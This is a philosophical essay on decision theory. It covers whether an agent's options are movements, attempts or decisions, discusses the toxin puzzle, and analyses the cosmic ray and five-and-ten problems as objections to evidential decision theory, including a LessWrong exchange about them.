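Pollock had already rejected decisions as options, partly because of their side effects. He wrote that deciding to run for Congress might make his wife angry and make him feel guilty, though once he was running she might be excited and he might see that it was right. He thought the effects of deciding were irrelevant to whether he should run. But if he can't run without first deciding to, the anger and guilt count against running, so Hedden's treatment seems better.

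Pollock also objected that people often decide to go shopping and then get distracted. This reduces the value of deciding to go, he argued, but it doesn't bear on whether they should go. Failing to follow through can matter much more than it does in his example, where little is lost if the trip never happens. Hedden discusses a professor who is invited to write an article. Accepting and writing would be best, declining second best, and accepting without writing worst. The professor is able to write it but believes he would put it off for ever. The case resembles the ravine, except that his will is likely to fail instead of his legs. If accepting and writing is an option, he ought to do it, yet he also ought to decline, because accepting would probably end badly. If his options are decisions, there is no conflict, and he should decide to decline.

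This may seem too lenient, since it excuses the professor by treating his laziness as a fact about the world. Hedden replies that the professor doesn't deserve criticism for declining, but may still deserve it for being weak-willed, or for believing without good evidence that he is.

### When the decision itself may fail

The argument for decisions is strongest if people always know which decisions they can make. Pollock mentions a doubt about whether an addicted smoker can really decide to stop or can only say that he has. Philosophers usually discuss a more artificial case from Harry Frankfurt, in which a demon watches someone's brain and intervenes if she is about to make a particular decision. The demon's presence doesn't depend on her beliefs or desires, so two people with the same minds may be able to make different decisions.

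Hedden answers that rational requirements don't apply to someone whose decisions a demon would block. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, objects that this excuses too much. Suppose a man can invest his savings, spend them on lottery tickets, or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would stop him if he were about to choose the woodchipper, but he never considers it. If he buys the tickets, he has still chosen badly. Hedden later limited the exemption to cases where a demon would block the option that looks best. Koon replies with a case in which an imp would stop the man from investing. If the man chose the woodchipper over the tickets, he would surely still be irrational.

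Koon also has a general argument that no account of options can meet the requirements of ability and supervenience together:

1. Any agent could have an exact mental duplicate who dies in the next instant, perhaps under an unseen bus.
2. The duplicate has no time to carry out any option, because even making a decision takes time.
3. By the ability requirement, the duplicate has no options.
4. By the supervenience requirement, the original agent has no options either.

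Since people do have options, one of the requirements must be rejected. Koon keeps the ability requirement, because without it people would be at fault for not having cured cancer. A defender of supervenience could restrict it to duplicates who live long enough to decide, but this would give up the claim that a person's present state of mind alone determines her options, because how long she will live is not a fact about that state.

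In Koon's account, an option specifies how the agent will use every muscle and mental faculty under her conscious control over the next short interval. Setting off for Damascus with the left foot is a different option from setting off with the right. Her options include only the combinations she can really perform, whether or not she knows she can.

This gives a plausible answer when a demon removes an option, but a worse one when the agent is unsure what her own body can do. If your right finger has recovered, wiggling it is an option worth $100, and you seem to be at fault for taking the safe $10, even if your credence in recovery was only 5%. Koon recognises the problem in the case of someone who can walk a tightrope across a canyon but isn't certain of it, and reports that Hedden gave up the belief requirement because of this kind of uncertainty. Koon would prefer to require that the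 agent ought to believe, on her evidence, that she can do it. But that requirement is either met or not, while the value of trying depends on how probable recovery is. With a 50% chance of recovery, you have no good reason to believe that you can wiggle the finger, yet trying is worth $50.

The original problem returns when an agent is unsure whether she will manage to make a decision. Suppose the hiker can take a path on the left, worth 10, or a path on the right, worth 5. She has a credence of 0.1 that a demon will throw her into the ravine as soon as her brain begins to settle on the left. If she decides on the left, no demon has stopped her, so that decision is worth 10 and seems better than deciding on the right. But beginning to make it is worth −1, just as the jump was. Schwarz notices this difficulty and is inclined to restrict decision theory to agents who have full control over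 their decisions. He admits that he may also have to exclude agents who merely suspect that they lack it.

### How finely to describe an option

Even when nothing threatens to block a decision, it can be hard to say what the decision is. Jeffrey's marksman can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways, and he adjusts it when the wind picks up. "I decide to shoot at the target" fits all of them. To pick out just one, theQuoted decision would have to specify the exact forces on his joints, which he doesn't know. Schwarz remarks that nobody would call him irrational for failing to win a prize offered for one exact combination of forces.

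Schwarz's solution comes from the way engineers program robots. A robot has a stock of motor commands, and it learns by experience how likely each command is to produce a given movement under given conditions. He proposes that people have something similar, which he calls control states. These are the inner states through which beliefs and desires direct behaviour. Each control state X has its own label X* in the agent's system of probabilities, and the labels are her options. A label doesn't describe a movement, a nerve signal or the content of a decision. The agent knows it only through what she expects to follow from it. The hiker might have

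P(land | X*) = 0.9 and P(fall | X*) = 0.1,

and so give X* a value of −1. For the man who may be paralysed, choosing the label that normally raises his arms leaves his credence in paralysis at 1%, and he has no reason to choose it unless he wants his arms up.

This supplies what Jeffrey's account lacked. The robot on the slippery floor keeps the same label but changes the probabilities attached to it. The agent can also be certain of her choice without being certain of any fact about the world, since X* is not a claim about the world. The drawback is that she can no longer put her options into words. Schwarz considers this harmless in practice, because a rough description such as "eat a berry from the bush" usually leads to the same choice.

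Two actions can also differ too slightly for the agent to choose between them. *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek, 2024) raises this problem for the moral theory that an act is right if it has the best consequences. Suppose God told you that arriving at a pub 17 milliseconds after a certain second would lead to a wonderful future, and arriving one millisecond later would lead to a terrible one. You couldn't use the information, because you can't time your arrival so precisely. Hájek calls this inability clumsiness, and concludes that the two arrivals are not separate options.

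Clumsiness explains why the hiker lacks the option of landing, even though some of the jumps her body could make would land her safely. Whether she lands may depend on tiny differences in how hard she pushes off, which she can't control. She can choose only to jump and roughly how hard. In Hájek's view, that description is too imprecise to settle what would happen if she jumped. She might land and she might fall, so it is false that she would land and false that she would fall.

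If Hájek is right, theories that rely on what would happen if the agent acted, such as Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT, have a problem. A hiker who agreed with him would give no credence to either claim about what would happen if they jumped, so the jump would have no sensible value. Philosophers who think that one of the claims is true, but that nobody can know which, can keep such a theory and assign the claims credences of 0.9 and 0.1. Hájek prefers to use the probability of each outcome given the act. These probabilities are less sensitive to the details of how the act is done. For example, a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads however one tosses it.

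### A reward for intending

In all these examples the agent wants the result of an act, and the question is how to allow for failure. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which the agent is rewarded for intending an act, whether or not she performs it. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether you have that intention. You keep the money even if you later change your mind and don't drink. The contract forbids tricks such as hypnosis or hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink.

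Suppose the illness is as bad for you as losing $10,000.

| At midnight | Drink the toxin | Don't drink it |
|---|---|---|
| You intend to drink | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| You don't intend to drink | −$10,000 | $0 |

Drinking costs $10,000 in either row, so if the options are movements, you should not drink. Intending to drink is worth at least $990,000 more than not intending to, provided you act the same way afterwards, so if the options are intentions, you should intend to drink. But at midnight you know that by the afternoon the money will either already be in your account or not, and that you will have no reason to drink. So you expect not to drink, and it seems you cannot intend to. Planning to form the intention and drop it after midnight doesn't help, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink.

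Kavka concludes that people only partly control their intentions. A person's intentions depend on her reasons for the act, much as her beliefs depend on her evidence, and a reward for intending to drink the toxin isn't a reason to drink it. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) modeled the puzzle mathematically to find the best course of action, but judged the model useless to a rational player because the action it picked out was irrational.

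Hedden uses the puzzle to support Bratman's condition on what people can decide. Since you believe that you would change your mind, deciding to drink isn't an option, and you aren't irrational for missing the million. Koon's ability requirement rules out the option in the same way. An unusually stubborn person might still have it. Kavka mentions people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves, and such a person could promise to drink, collect the money and be ill.

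Someone unsure whether she can form an intention is in the same position as someone unsure whether her finger will move, and ranking attempts suits her better. Kavka's story ends with the agent gritting her teeth as midnight approaches and muttering that she will drink the toxin. If this attempt gave her even a 1% chance of forming the intention, it would be worth about $10,000.

The puzzle is a bigger problem for Schwarz, who counts a decision as available to you if some variation in your beliefs and desires would lead you to make it. Anyone who liked being ill would intend to drink the toxin, so that decision seems available to you, and it is by far the most valuable. Schwarz says he has not specified which variations count. He could exclude those that change how much you dislike the toxin, or he could say that choosing a control state gives you only some small probability of having the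 intention. The second reply treats intending as a result that you may fail to achieve, like landing on the far side of the ravine.

### Where the regress can stop

No one in this dispute has found an act that is certain to succeed, and the regress of trying shows that looking for a more internal act won't produce one. The hiker can choose without one, but she needs to know whether the failures she leaves out would change her choice. Suppose there is a small probability e that she will have a stroke before she can begin anything, and that the result is worth W. An option worth V without the risk is worth (1 − e) × V + e × W with it. If e and W are the same for jumping and for walking, the difference in value between the two options is multiplied by 1 − e and their order stays the same. She can therefore leave out the stroke, but she has to include the risk of falling because only jumping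 carries it.

So the series can stop at the first level where the remaining risk is the same for every option. That level may be movements when someone chooses between two buttons, attempts when one of her fingers may be paralysed, and decisions when God punishes people for deciding. The man who feared paralysis went wrong by comparing movements. Since a paralysed man never raises his arms, the whole risk of paralysis counted against keeping them still. If he had compared attempts, he could have ignored that risk, because paralysis was equally likely whatever he tried to do.

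## The cosmic ray problem and the case against evidential decision theory

An agent who is certain that she will take $1 cannot use EDT to work out whether $100 would be better. Conditioning on her taking the $100 would mean dividing by a probability of zero, a difficulty that Yudkowsky and Soares trace to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Defenders of EDT usually reply that nobody should be so certain, because a cosmic ray could strike her brain and make her take the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares devised the cosmic ray problem to show that this small uncertainty doesn't save the theory.

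In the problem, an agent called Eve must take either $1 or $100. There is a vanishingly small probability that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she will have to go to hospital and pay $1,000 for a check-up. For simplicity, suppose that she always learns of it, and that a ray is equally likely whichever sum she has decided to take.

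Taking the $100 seems obviously right. But suppose Eve follows EDT and believes that she almost always takes the $1. The argument against EDT then runs as follows:

1. Eve is almost certain that she will settle on the $1.
2. So if she takes the $100, a ray has almost certainly made her do it.
3. Taking the $100 would therefore mean gaining $100 and paying $1,000, a net loss of $900, while taking the $1 would mean gaining $1.
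4. EDT ranks each act by its expected value conditional on her taking it, so under EDT she should take the $1.
5. Taking the $1 costs her $99 and does nothing to protect her from rays.
6. A theory that recommends such a choice is mistaken.

Premise 5 is easy to check. If a ray strikes once in a million choices, then over a million such choices Eve would collect about $1 million and pay for about one check-up. Someone who decided on the $100 every time would collect about $100 million and also pay for about one check-up. Premise 4 treats the movement as the option. Someone who ranks attempts instead, as *Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018) does, will try for the $100.

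*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) had already described an agent that almost always takes an inferior action and takes the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it took the best action, it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. An agent following EDT might therefore mistake the inferior action for the best one.

### How sure she has to be

"Almost certain" covers a wide range of credences, and most of them don't lead Eve to refuse the $100. Let r be the chance of a ray and q her credence that she will settle on the $100. There are two ways for her to end up taking it. She may settle on the $1 and have a ray reverse her choice, which has probability r(1 − q), or she may settle on the $100 and meet no ray, which has probability q(1 − r). So

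P(ray | takes $100) = r(1 − q) / (r(1 − q) + q(1 − r)).

This is the same calculation as for a press on 4 in the lift. The two acts are then worth

- taking the $100: 100 − 1,000 × P(ray | takes $100)
- taking the $1: 1 − 1,000 × P(ray | takes $1).

If q is small, a ray is very unlikely given that she takes the $1, so the expected value of taking the $1 is almost exactly $1. Taking the $100 has a lower expected value if P(ray | takes $100) is above 0.099. For r = one in a million, this happens only if q is below about 9.1 in a million.

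| Credence that she settles on the $100 (q) | Chance of a ray if she takes the $100 | Value of taking the $100 | Value of taking the $1 | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −$900 | $1 | $1 |
| one in a million | 50% | −$400 | $1 | $1 |
| one in 100,000 | 9.1% | $9.09 | $1 | $100 |
| one half | 0.0001% | just under $100 | just under $1 | $100 |

Under EDT, someone who is 99.99% sure that she will settle on the $1 should still take the $100. If she takes it, the chance that a ray is responsible is only about 1%, so taking it is worth about $90.

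When r is small, the threshold is roughly r × (c − 99)/99, where c is the cost in dollars of being hit. If the check-up cost $1,000,000, Eve would refuse the $100 at any q below about 1%. If it cost less than $99, she would never refuse, since the $100 would leave her better off even if she were certain to be hit. A more common disturbance raises the threshold and makes the problem less exotic. With the original $1,000 check-up and a ray one time in a hundred, the threshold is about 8%.

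### Beliefs that make themselves true

Eve's credence about her choice can change as she deliberates. If q starts at one in a million, EDT recommends the $1. Once she sees this, she has even more reason to expect to choose the $1, and q falls further. If q starts at one half, EDT recommends the $100, and q rises towards 1.

She can stop at either end. At q = 0 she expects to settle on the $1 and does so. At q = 1 she expects to settle on the $100 and does so, because taking the $1 would now be a sure sign of a ray and therefore worth $1 − $1,000 = −$999. Two agents with the same values, the same theory and the same chance of being hit can therefore make opposite choices, each having correctly predicted her own. A third belief could also be accurate. At the threshold the two acts are worth the same, so Eve might settle on the $100 about nine times in a million, as she expects to, but the slightest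 change in q would send her to one end or the other.

Eve won't discover her mistake through experience if she starts below the threshold. Suppose she faces the choice a million times and decides on the $1 each time. She takes the $100 about once, and then finds that a ray has hit her. A statistician studying her record would conclude that when Eve takes the $100, she needs a doctor. That conclusion is true, and a longer record would support it more strongly, because Eve never takes the $100 in good health, so she never finds out what would happen if she did.

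### What goes wrong in Eve's reasoning

Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the error to how EDT evaluates an act that the agent may not perform. Eve imagines taking the $100 by conditioning on it, which preserves every correlation between her act and the rest of the world, even those that no mechanism sustains. She therefore cannot consider taking the $100 with a healthy brain, although nothing prevents her from taking it that way. Agents who follow CDT or FDT take the $100 because they ignore the correlation between taking it and being hit by a cosmic ray.

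Soares and Fallenstein also distinguish what could in fact cause an agent to take an action from what would follow if the agent took it. Given Eve's habits, the most likely cause of her taking the $100 is a cosmic ray. Conditioning on the action supports this inference, which is useful to a doctor who sees her with the money, but Eve is deciding whether to take it and needs to know what she would gain. David Lewis had similarly objected that EDT recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news", in which people choose acts that would be good signs over acts that do good.

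Preserving correlations is not always a mistake, though. Yudkowsky and Soares accept EDT's answer to Newcomb's problem, but object to treating every correlation alike, whether it comes from a predictor who has modelled the agent or from a particle unrelated to her reasoning.

### The theory or the credences

A defender of EDT can accept the calculation and blame Eve's beliefs. Eve knows that she prefers $100 to $1, so without further information she should expect to settle on the $100. To refuse it, she must be more than about 110,000 to 1 confident that she will settle on the $1. Bad beliefs lead to bad choices under any theory. If a follower of CDT were convinced that touching the $100 note would give her a disease costing $1,000 to treat, she would refuse it too, and nobody would think this refuted CDT.

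The belief about the note is false, as anyone who touched the note would discover, but Eve's belief is accurate. She expects to settle on the $1, she does settle on it, and a ray is responsible whenever she takes the $100. *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?* (2025) discusses the claim that a wide range of beliefs remain undetermined even for someone who cares only about truth. Eve's prediction of her own choice seems to be one of them. She would be right whether she expected to settle on the $1 or the $100, so the aim of believing what is true doesn't determine which she should expect.

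The defender might therefore require Eve's belief to be supported by evidence as well as accurate. Nothing in the problem gives Eve a reason to start near q = 0, and a belief can be unreasonable even if holding it makes it true. But the problem could be changed to supply the missing evidence. Soares gives a stronger version in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). In this version the agent simply knows that she takes the $100 if and only if a ray hits her.

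If Eve learns this from an honest scientist who has never been wrong about her, she has excellent evidence for it. If she follows EDT, she then takes the $1, which makes the scientist right again. If he says the same thing to a follower of CDT, she takes the $100 and proves him wrong. Soares, at MIRI, argues that the story is consistent for the EDT agent but not for the CDT agent, and that this allows people to control an EDT agent by telling it facts about itself. Soares thinks the purpose of a decision theory is to make bad outcomes inconsistent in this way, so it counts in favour of CDT and FDT that they contradict the story.

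If Eve would have settled on the $100 had the scientist kept quiet, his statement is true only because he makes it. He could just as honestly have told her that she would settle on the $100, and she would have been $99 better off. He is therefore choosing her action by choosing which statement to make true. Eve is right to trust him, so it is hard to call her credence careless, and that makes a theory under which her trust costs her $99 harder to excuse.

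One possible repair is to let Eve compare the beliefs that would be accurate if she held them, and adopt the one with the best result. Expecting to settle on the $100 leads to almost $100, and expecting to settle on the $1 leads to almost $1, so she should expect to settle on the $100. This is the right answer, but it depends on the added rule. EDT ranks acts given the agent's credences, and gives no way to choose between two sets of credences that would both be accurate. The cosmic ray problem is therefore a good objection to the claim that following EDT with accurate beliefs is enough for rational choice, but a much weaker objection to using EDT with the beliefs people ordinarily have about themselves.

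### How Eve could come to believe it

Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why Eve almost always takes the $1, and when they imagine giving the same warning to followers of CDT and FDT, they describe the pattern as pure statistical happenstance. Eve's own reasoning can sustain her near certainty that she will settle on the $1, but it can't be the original explanation, because it favors the $1 only if she is already nearly certain.

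Eve might have acquired the belief from habit. Suppose the $100 notes used to be forgeries, so she always sensibly took the $1, but today they are real. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way of predicting from a record, the chance of a first exception after n identical choices is 1/(n + 2). To bring q below 9.1 in a million, Eve would need a record of about 110,000 choices, or three centuries of choosing once a day. If the check-up cost $1,000,000, about a hundred choices would be enough. Even then, a reasonable person would notice that her old reason for taking the $1 no longer applied and would stop relying on the record.

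Near-certainty about one's own choice can also be sensible. A careful driver may be almost sure that she won't swerve off a bridge, and that if she did, something must have gone wrong with her brain. The belief does no harm because she has plenty of other reasons to stay on the road. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the same distinction. It describes an agent that is confident it almost always takes the left path, and that would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits and driven it insane. The paper concludes that the agent has gone wrong if this reasoning is what causes it to always go left.

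They also show how an agent could reach a similar position by logic alone, without a habit or an informant. In their five-and-ten problem, a program designed to maximize money must take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It has access to its own code and searches for proofs about what it will receive if it takes each note. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so leads to more money, and otherwise takes the $10. No such proof ought to exist, but consider the statement S: "If the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0."

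1. Suppose that S has a proof. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the program gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false, and the program does not take the $10.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The program can prove this by examining its own code.
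5. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, anyone who can prove that a proof of S would make S true can also prove S.
6. So S does have a proof, and the program takes the $5.

The program rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 leads to nothing, and this is true only because it rejects the $10. Like Eve, it has made no false prediction and further thought would not help it, but unlike her, it didn't need to start with a strange belief about itself.

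The result depends on how the program works. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they designed it to take the $10 by default and the $5 in response to a proof. A program that looked for the shortest proof about either note would take the $10 in this simple case, because it is easy to show that each note is worth its face value. If its surroundings were harder to predict, the shortest proof might again be like the proof of S. Uncertainty often doesn't help, because a program that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same steps on the assumption that it does.

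People seem to avoid this mistake. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 may have absurd ideas about what would be true if she took the $5, perhaps that she would have to be blind. But these ideas only make the $5 look worse, and she still takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant find it puzzling that people so rarely take the $5 because of absurd ideas about the $10, when formal agents so easily do.

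### Cases that need no strange belief

Critics of EDT have other examples, in which the agent's view of herself is quite ordinary. In one from Soares and Fallenstein, an artificial agent trades on the stock market and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its code, finds out whether the scandal will happen. If there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse, he sends a message that asks for $100 million and explains all this.

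Once the message arrives, an agent that pays loses $100 million and there is no scandal, while an agent that refuses loses $150 million because there is one. An EDT agent therefore pays, although paying has no effect on the scandal. The expected loss is 0.004 × 150 + 0.996 × 100 = $100.2 million for an agent disposed to pay, and 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million for an agent disposed to refuse.

The link between paying and the absence of a scandal comes from the researcher's rule and holds whether the agent's credence that it will pay is 1% or 99%, so blaming the agent's credences doesn't help here. Yudkowsky and Soares, who tell a similar story about termites, add that Eve would pay even if she understood her own motives perfectly. A defender of EDT can still point out that agents who pay lose less than others who receive the message, but this is because the researcher sends payers the message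 only when there is no scandal. He writes to payers 99.6% of the time and to agents who refuse only 0.4% of the time.

This example still needs a remarkable predictor. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, offer an example in which the agent only has to predict himself. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will free John if it lands heads or torture him if tails. In each of two rounds they show him a light, which is red with 90% probability after tails and green with 90% probability after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will make the same choice each time he sees red.

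John sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 0.9. If he does pay, red is weaker evidence of tails, because he may be in the second round after a green light in the first, or he may have rigged the present light himself. His credence in torture then falls to between 0.5 and 0.9, or about 0.87 if he gives equal weight to every occasion on which he might see red. Under EDT he should therefore pay, even though paying only makes the light less informative. Under both CDT and FDT, he should keep the dollar.

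The memory loss makes the example open to dispute. Some philosophers hold that the only evidence about the coin John gets from seeing red now is that he sees red at least once. On that view, his credence in torture is about 0.84 whether he pays or not, and EDT gives him no reason to pay. But Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the view has an awkward consequence. Suppose the kidnappers replaced each green light with two greens and a red, and each red light with one green and two reds. John would be sure to see both colours however the coin landed, so on this view he could never learn anything about the coin from the lights.

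## Intended or observed: two readings of the cosmic ray problem

In the cosmic ray problem, a ray makes Eve do the opposite of what she would have done otherwise. Two different events fit this description. Eve may decide on the $1 and reach for it, but a ray sends her hand to the $100. Or she may be about to decide on the $1 when a ray makes her decide on the $100 instead, which she then takes. In both cases, she takes the $100, would have taken the $1 without the ray, and owes $1,000 for a check-up. But she intended to take the $1 in the first case and the $100 in the second.

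The word "otherwise" causes the ambiguity, because it compares what Eve does with what she would have done without the ray and leaves open what she meant to do. Only the first event is a slip, since in the second she does what she intends. The difference does not affect the original argument against EDT, in which Eve's options are the sums she might take and the $100 in her hand is evidence of a ray. It matters a great deal if her options are the sums she might try to take.

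### Attempting one sum and taking the other

*Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018), an essay by shminux, a user of the online forum LessWrong, adopts the first reading. On this reading, Eve decides to take one sum, ends up with the other, and realises afterwards that a ray has struck her. For example, she thinks "let me take the $100" and then finds the $1 in her hand. The reverse slip is also possible, and shminux assumes that a ray strikes with the same probability p whichever sum she attempts to take.

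If Eve attempts to take the $100, she gets it with probability 1 − p. With probability p she gets $1 and a bill for $1,000. The attempt is therefore worth

(1 − p) × 100 + p × (1 − 1,000) = 100 − 1,099p.

If she attempts to take the $1, she gets it with probability 1 − p, and with probability p she gets $100 and the same bill. This attempt is worth

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (100 − 1,000) = 1 − 901p.

Subtracting the second value from the first gives 99 − 198p, or 99 × (1 − 2p). Attempting to take the $100 is therefore better whenever p is below one half, as shminux also concludes. If p is one in a million, the risk of a ray lowers the value of attempting to take the $100 by about a hundredth of a cent.

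The order reverses when p is above one half. If p is 0.9, attempting to take the $100 is worth −$889.10 and attempting to take the $1 is worth −$809.90. Eve's expected cost for check-ups is $900 in either case, but she is more likely to get the $100 by aiming for the $1.

Neither value depends on what Eve expects to do. In the original argument, she had to estimate how likely she was to decide on the $100 before she could work out what taking it would indicate. Here the chance of a ray is p whichever sum she attempts to take, so even a long record of attempting to take the $1 gives her no reason to do it again. If she were certain that she would attempt to take the $1, conditioning on the other attempt would still require dividing by zero. The slightest doubt removes this difficulty, whereas in the original problem she still refused the $100 when she had a slight doubt.

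### The same worlds, grouped differently

shminux presents this calculation as an instance of a general method. In this view, people don't change the world by deciding, and a person who makes a decision is only finding out which of several possible worlds she lives in. To analyse a dilemma, one should list the possible worlds, give each a probability and a payoff, and compare the averages. shminux thinks that this avoids the disputes about causes and counterfactuals that divide EDT, CDT and FDT.

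Listing the worlds isn't enough to solve Eve's problem, however. Let q be her credence that she will attempt to take the $100. There are four possible worlds:

| World | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts $100, no ray | q(1 − p) | $100 |
| Attempts $100, ray | qp | −$999 |
| Attempts $1, no ray | (1 − q)(1 − p) | $1 |
| Attempts $1, ray | (1 − q)p | −$900 |

The value of attempting to take the $100 is the average of the payoffs in the first two worlds, weighted by their probabilities. Both probabilities contain q, which cancels out, leaving 100 − 1,099p. The value of taking the $100 is the same weighted average for the first and last worlds, the two in which Eve ends up with it. If p and q are both one in a million, these two worlds are equally likely and the average is −$400, as in the original argument.

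The puzzle disappears because shminux groups the worlds by what Eve attempts. The idea that deciding is a kind of discovery doesn't require this grouping. Eve could equally well discover which world she lives in by looking at the money in her hand. She would then group the worlds by the sum taken, and the puzzle would return.

A commenter on shminux's essay made a related criticism, that nobody has a formal procedure for listing the possible worlds. The commenter suggested that a program that knows its own code could assign probabilities to its possible outputs, then choose the one with the highest expected value conditional on its being the output. But the best available way of assigning these probabilities gives undefined results when conditioning on very rare events, which the commenter compared to the cosmic ray problem. shminux replied that the essay only described which possible worlds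 were better for a given person and didn't propose a decision theory. This makes the essay hard to use as a defence of any theory, though its calculation can still guide someone deciding what to attempt.

### The missing $1,000

In December 2019, shminux recommended the same method in the comments on a post by Chris Leong, another LessWrong user. Leong's post asked why people readily imagine someone smoking without the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, but resist imagining someone taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem after a perfect predictor has foreseen that they will take one. Part of Leong's answer was that a person's brain and decision are hard to separate. A chip could receive the brain's output and make the final decision, but Leong thought that adding it would change the problem.

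In shminux's reading, the cosmic ray problem already contains something like that chip, because a ray can intervene between Eve's decision and her movement. Leong didn't object to this reading at first, but asked why shminux's calculation ignored the $1,000 check-up bill. Without the bill, attempting to take the $100 is worth 100 − 99p and attempting to take the $1 is worth 1 + 99p. The difference is 99 − 198p, the same as with the bill included. Leong agreed that ignoring the bill was the correct way to reason, but said shminux hadn't justified it.

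shminux answered that a ray is equally likely whichever sum Eve attempts to take, so the bill has no bearing on her decision. Leong was not satisfied, and suspected shminux of simplifying some problems in advance without explaining how. What general rule allowed the $1,000 to be removed, and what would happen if the hospital charged $999 when Eve chose the $1 and $1,000 otherwise? Leong added that removing the $1,000 took away what had made the problem challenging, so that solving the rest didn't count for much.

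shminux responded by asking what the sentence about the ray meant observationally: what does the agent intend to do, and what actually happens? The thread ended with that question, and Leong did not answer it.

### When the bill can be left out

It is possible to state the rule Leong asked for. Let p and c be the chance of a ray and the size of the bill, in dollars, if Eve attempts to take the $100, and let p′ and c′ be the corresponding figures if she attempts to take the $1. Then

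- attempting to take the $100 is worth 100 − 99p − pc
- attempting to take the $1 is worth 1 + 99p′ − p′c′.

The terms pc and p′c′ are the expected bills. Eve can leave them out when she compares the two attempts only if they are equal, because then they cancel. The hiker could ignore a stroke for the same reason, since it was equally likely whether she jumped or walked.

Leong's question about unequal bills is ambiguous because "chose", like "would have done", can refer to the intended action or the observed one. If the hospital bases its bill on the sum Eve meant to take, charging $999 for the $1 and $1,000 for the $100, then attempting to take the $1 is worth 1 − 900p and attempting to take the $100 is worth 100 − 1,099p. If it bases the bill on the sum she took, a ray that strikes while she is attempting to take the $100 leaves her with $1 and a bill for $999, and the values become 1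 − 901p and 100 − 1,098p.

shminux also mentioned two changes that would make the bill relevant. Rays might strike only people who take the $100, or people who take the $100 while intending to take the $1 might not bother with a check-up. The first of these is ambiguous too. If "take" refers to what Eve ends up with, then rays strike only agents who intend to take the $1. If it refers to what she is trying to do, rays strike only agents who intend to take the $100. The table gives the results for all these cases, with p as the chance of a ray wherever one can strike.

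| Version | Attempting $100 | Attempting $1 | Attempting $100 is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 − 1,099p | 1 − 901p | p is below 50% |
| Bill is $1 lower if she intended the $1 | 100 − 1,099p | 1 − 900p | p is below 49.7% |
| Bill is $1 lower if she took the $1 | 100 − 1,098p | 1 − 901p | p is below 50.3% |
| No check-up if she intended the $1 | 100 − 1,099p | 1 + 99p | p is below 8.3% |
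| Rays strike only if she intends the $100 | 100 − 1,099p | 1 | p is below 9.0% |
| Rays strike only if she intends the $1 | 100 | 1 − 901p | p is above 0 (or equal to it) |

The one-dollar difference in the bill hardly matters. If p is one in a million, Eve should aim for the $1 only if the bill after a failed attempt to take the $100 is at least about $99 million higher than the bill after a failed attempt to take the $1. The difference matters just as little to the original argument. If Eve is certain that a ray is responsible whenever she takes the $100, taking it costs her $900 or $899, depending on how the hospital sets its charge.

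In the version where rays strike only agents who intend to take the $1, Eve can avoid rays by aiming for the $100, which she will then certainly get. But if she compares taking the $1 with taking the $100, she may not aim for the $100. When p and her credence that she will aim for the $100 are both one in a million, the chance of a ray given that she takes the $100 is about 50%. Taking it is therefore worth about −$400, so she aims for the $1 to avoid evidence that a ray has struck her, even though only aiming for the $1 exposes her to rays. An evidential theory that ranked attempts would recommend aiming for the $100, because learning that she had done so would be excellent news.

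Leong was therefore right that dropping the bill needed a justification, and shminux's reply gave one for the case under discussion. But the problem is easy because a ray is assumed to be equally likely whichever sum Eve attempts to take, not because the bill is dropped. Including the full $1,000 doesn't change shminux's answer. If an intention to take the $100 were itself a sign that a ray had struck, the expected bills would differ greatly and the problem would be hard again.

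### On the way to the hand

Whether an intention can be evidence that a ray has struck depends on where the ray strikes. In a robot, a ray could flip a bit in the stored information about the notes, in the stored choice of action, or in the signal to the arm. In Eve, the corresponding places are the beliefs from which she deliberates, the step at which she forms an intention, and the path from her intention to her hand.

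If the ray strikes on the path to her hand, it arrives after she has formed her intention and cannot have influenced it. Suppose also, as before, that the chance of a ray is the same whichever sum she attempts to take. Then

P(ray | intends $100) = P(ray | intends $1) = p.

This is the case shminux analysed. Ranking attempts resolves the puzzle, even if Eve always attempts to take the $1 and has therefore never taken the $100 without being hit. Her record is evidence that she has been hit if she takes the $100, but not that attempting to take it is dangerous.

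A defender of the original argument could reply that shminux has changed EDT instead of vindicating it. Yudkowsky and Soares define the theory over acts, and Eve's act is taking the $100. Their objection to that theory stands. But someone who thinks rational choice should follow the evidence need not accept their list of options, and there are independent reasons to think that an agent who may fail to act as intended chooses only what to attempt.

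### While the intention is forming

Now suppose that Eve's deliberation favours the $1, but a ray strikes as she is making up her mind and gives her an intention to take the $100. Her hand then does what she intends. Let p be the chance of such a ray, whichever sum her deliberation favours, and let q now be her credence that she would settle on the $100 if no ray struck. The formula from the original argument then applies, with the intention in place of the act:

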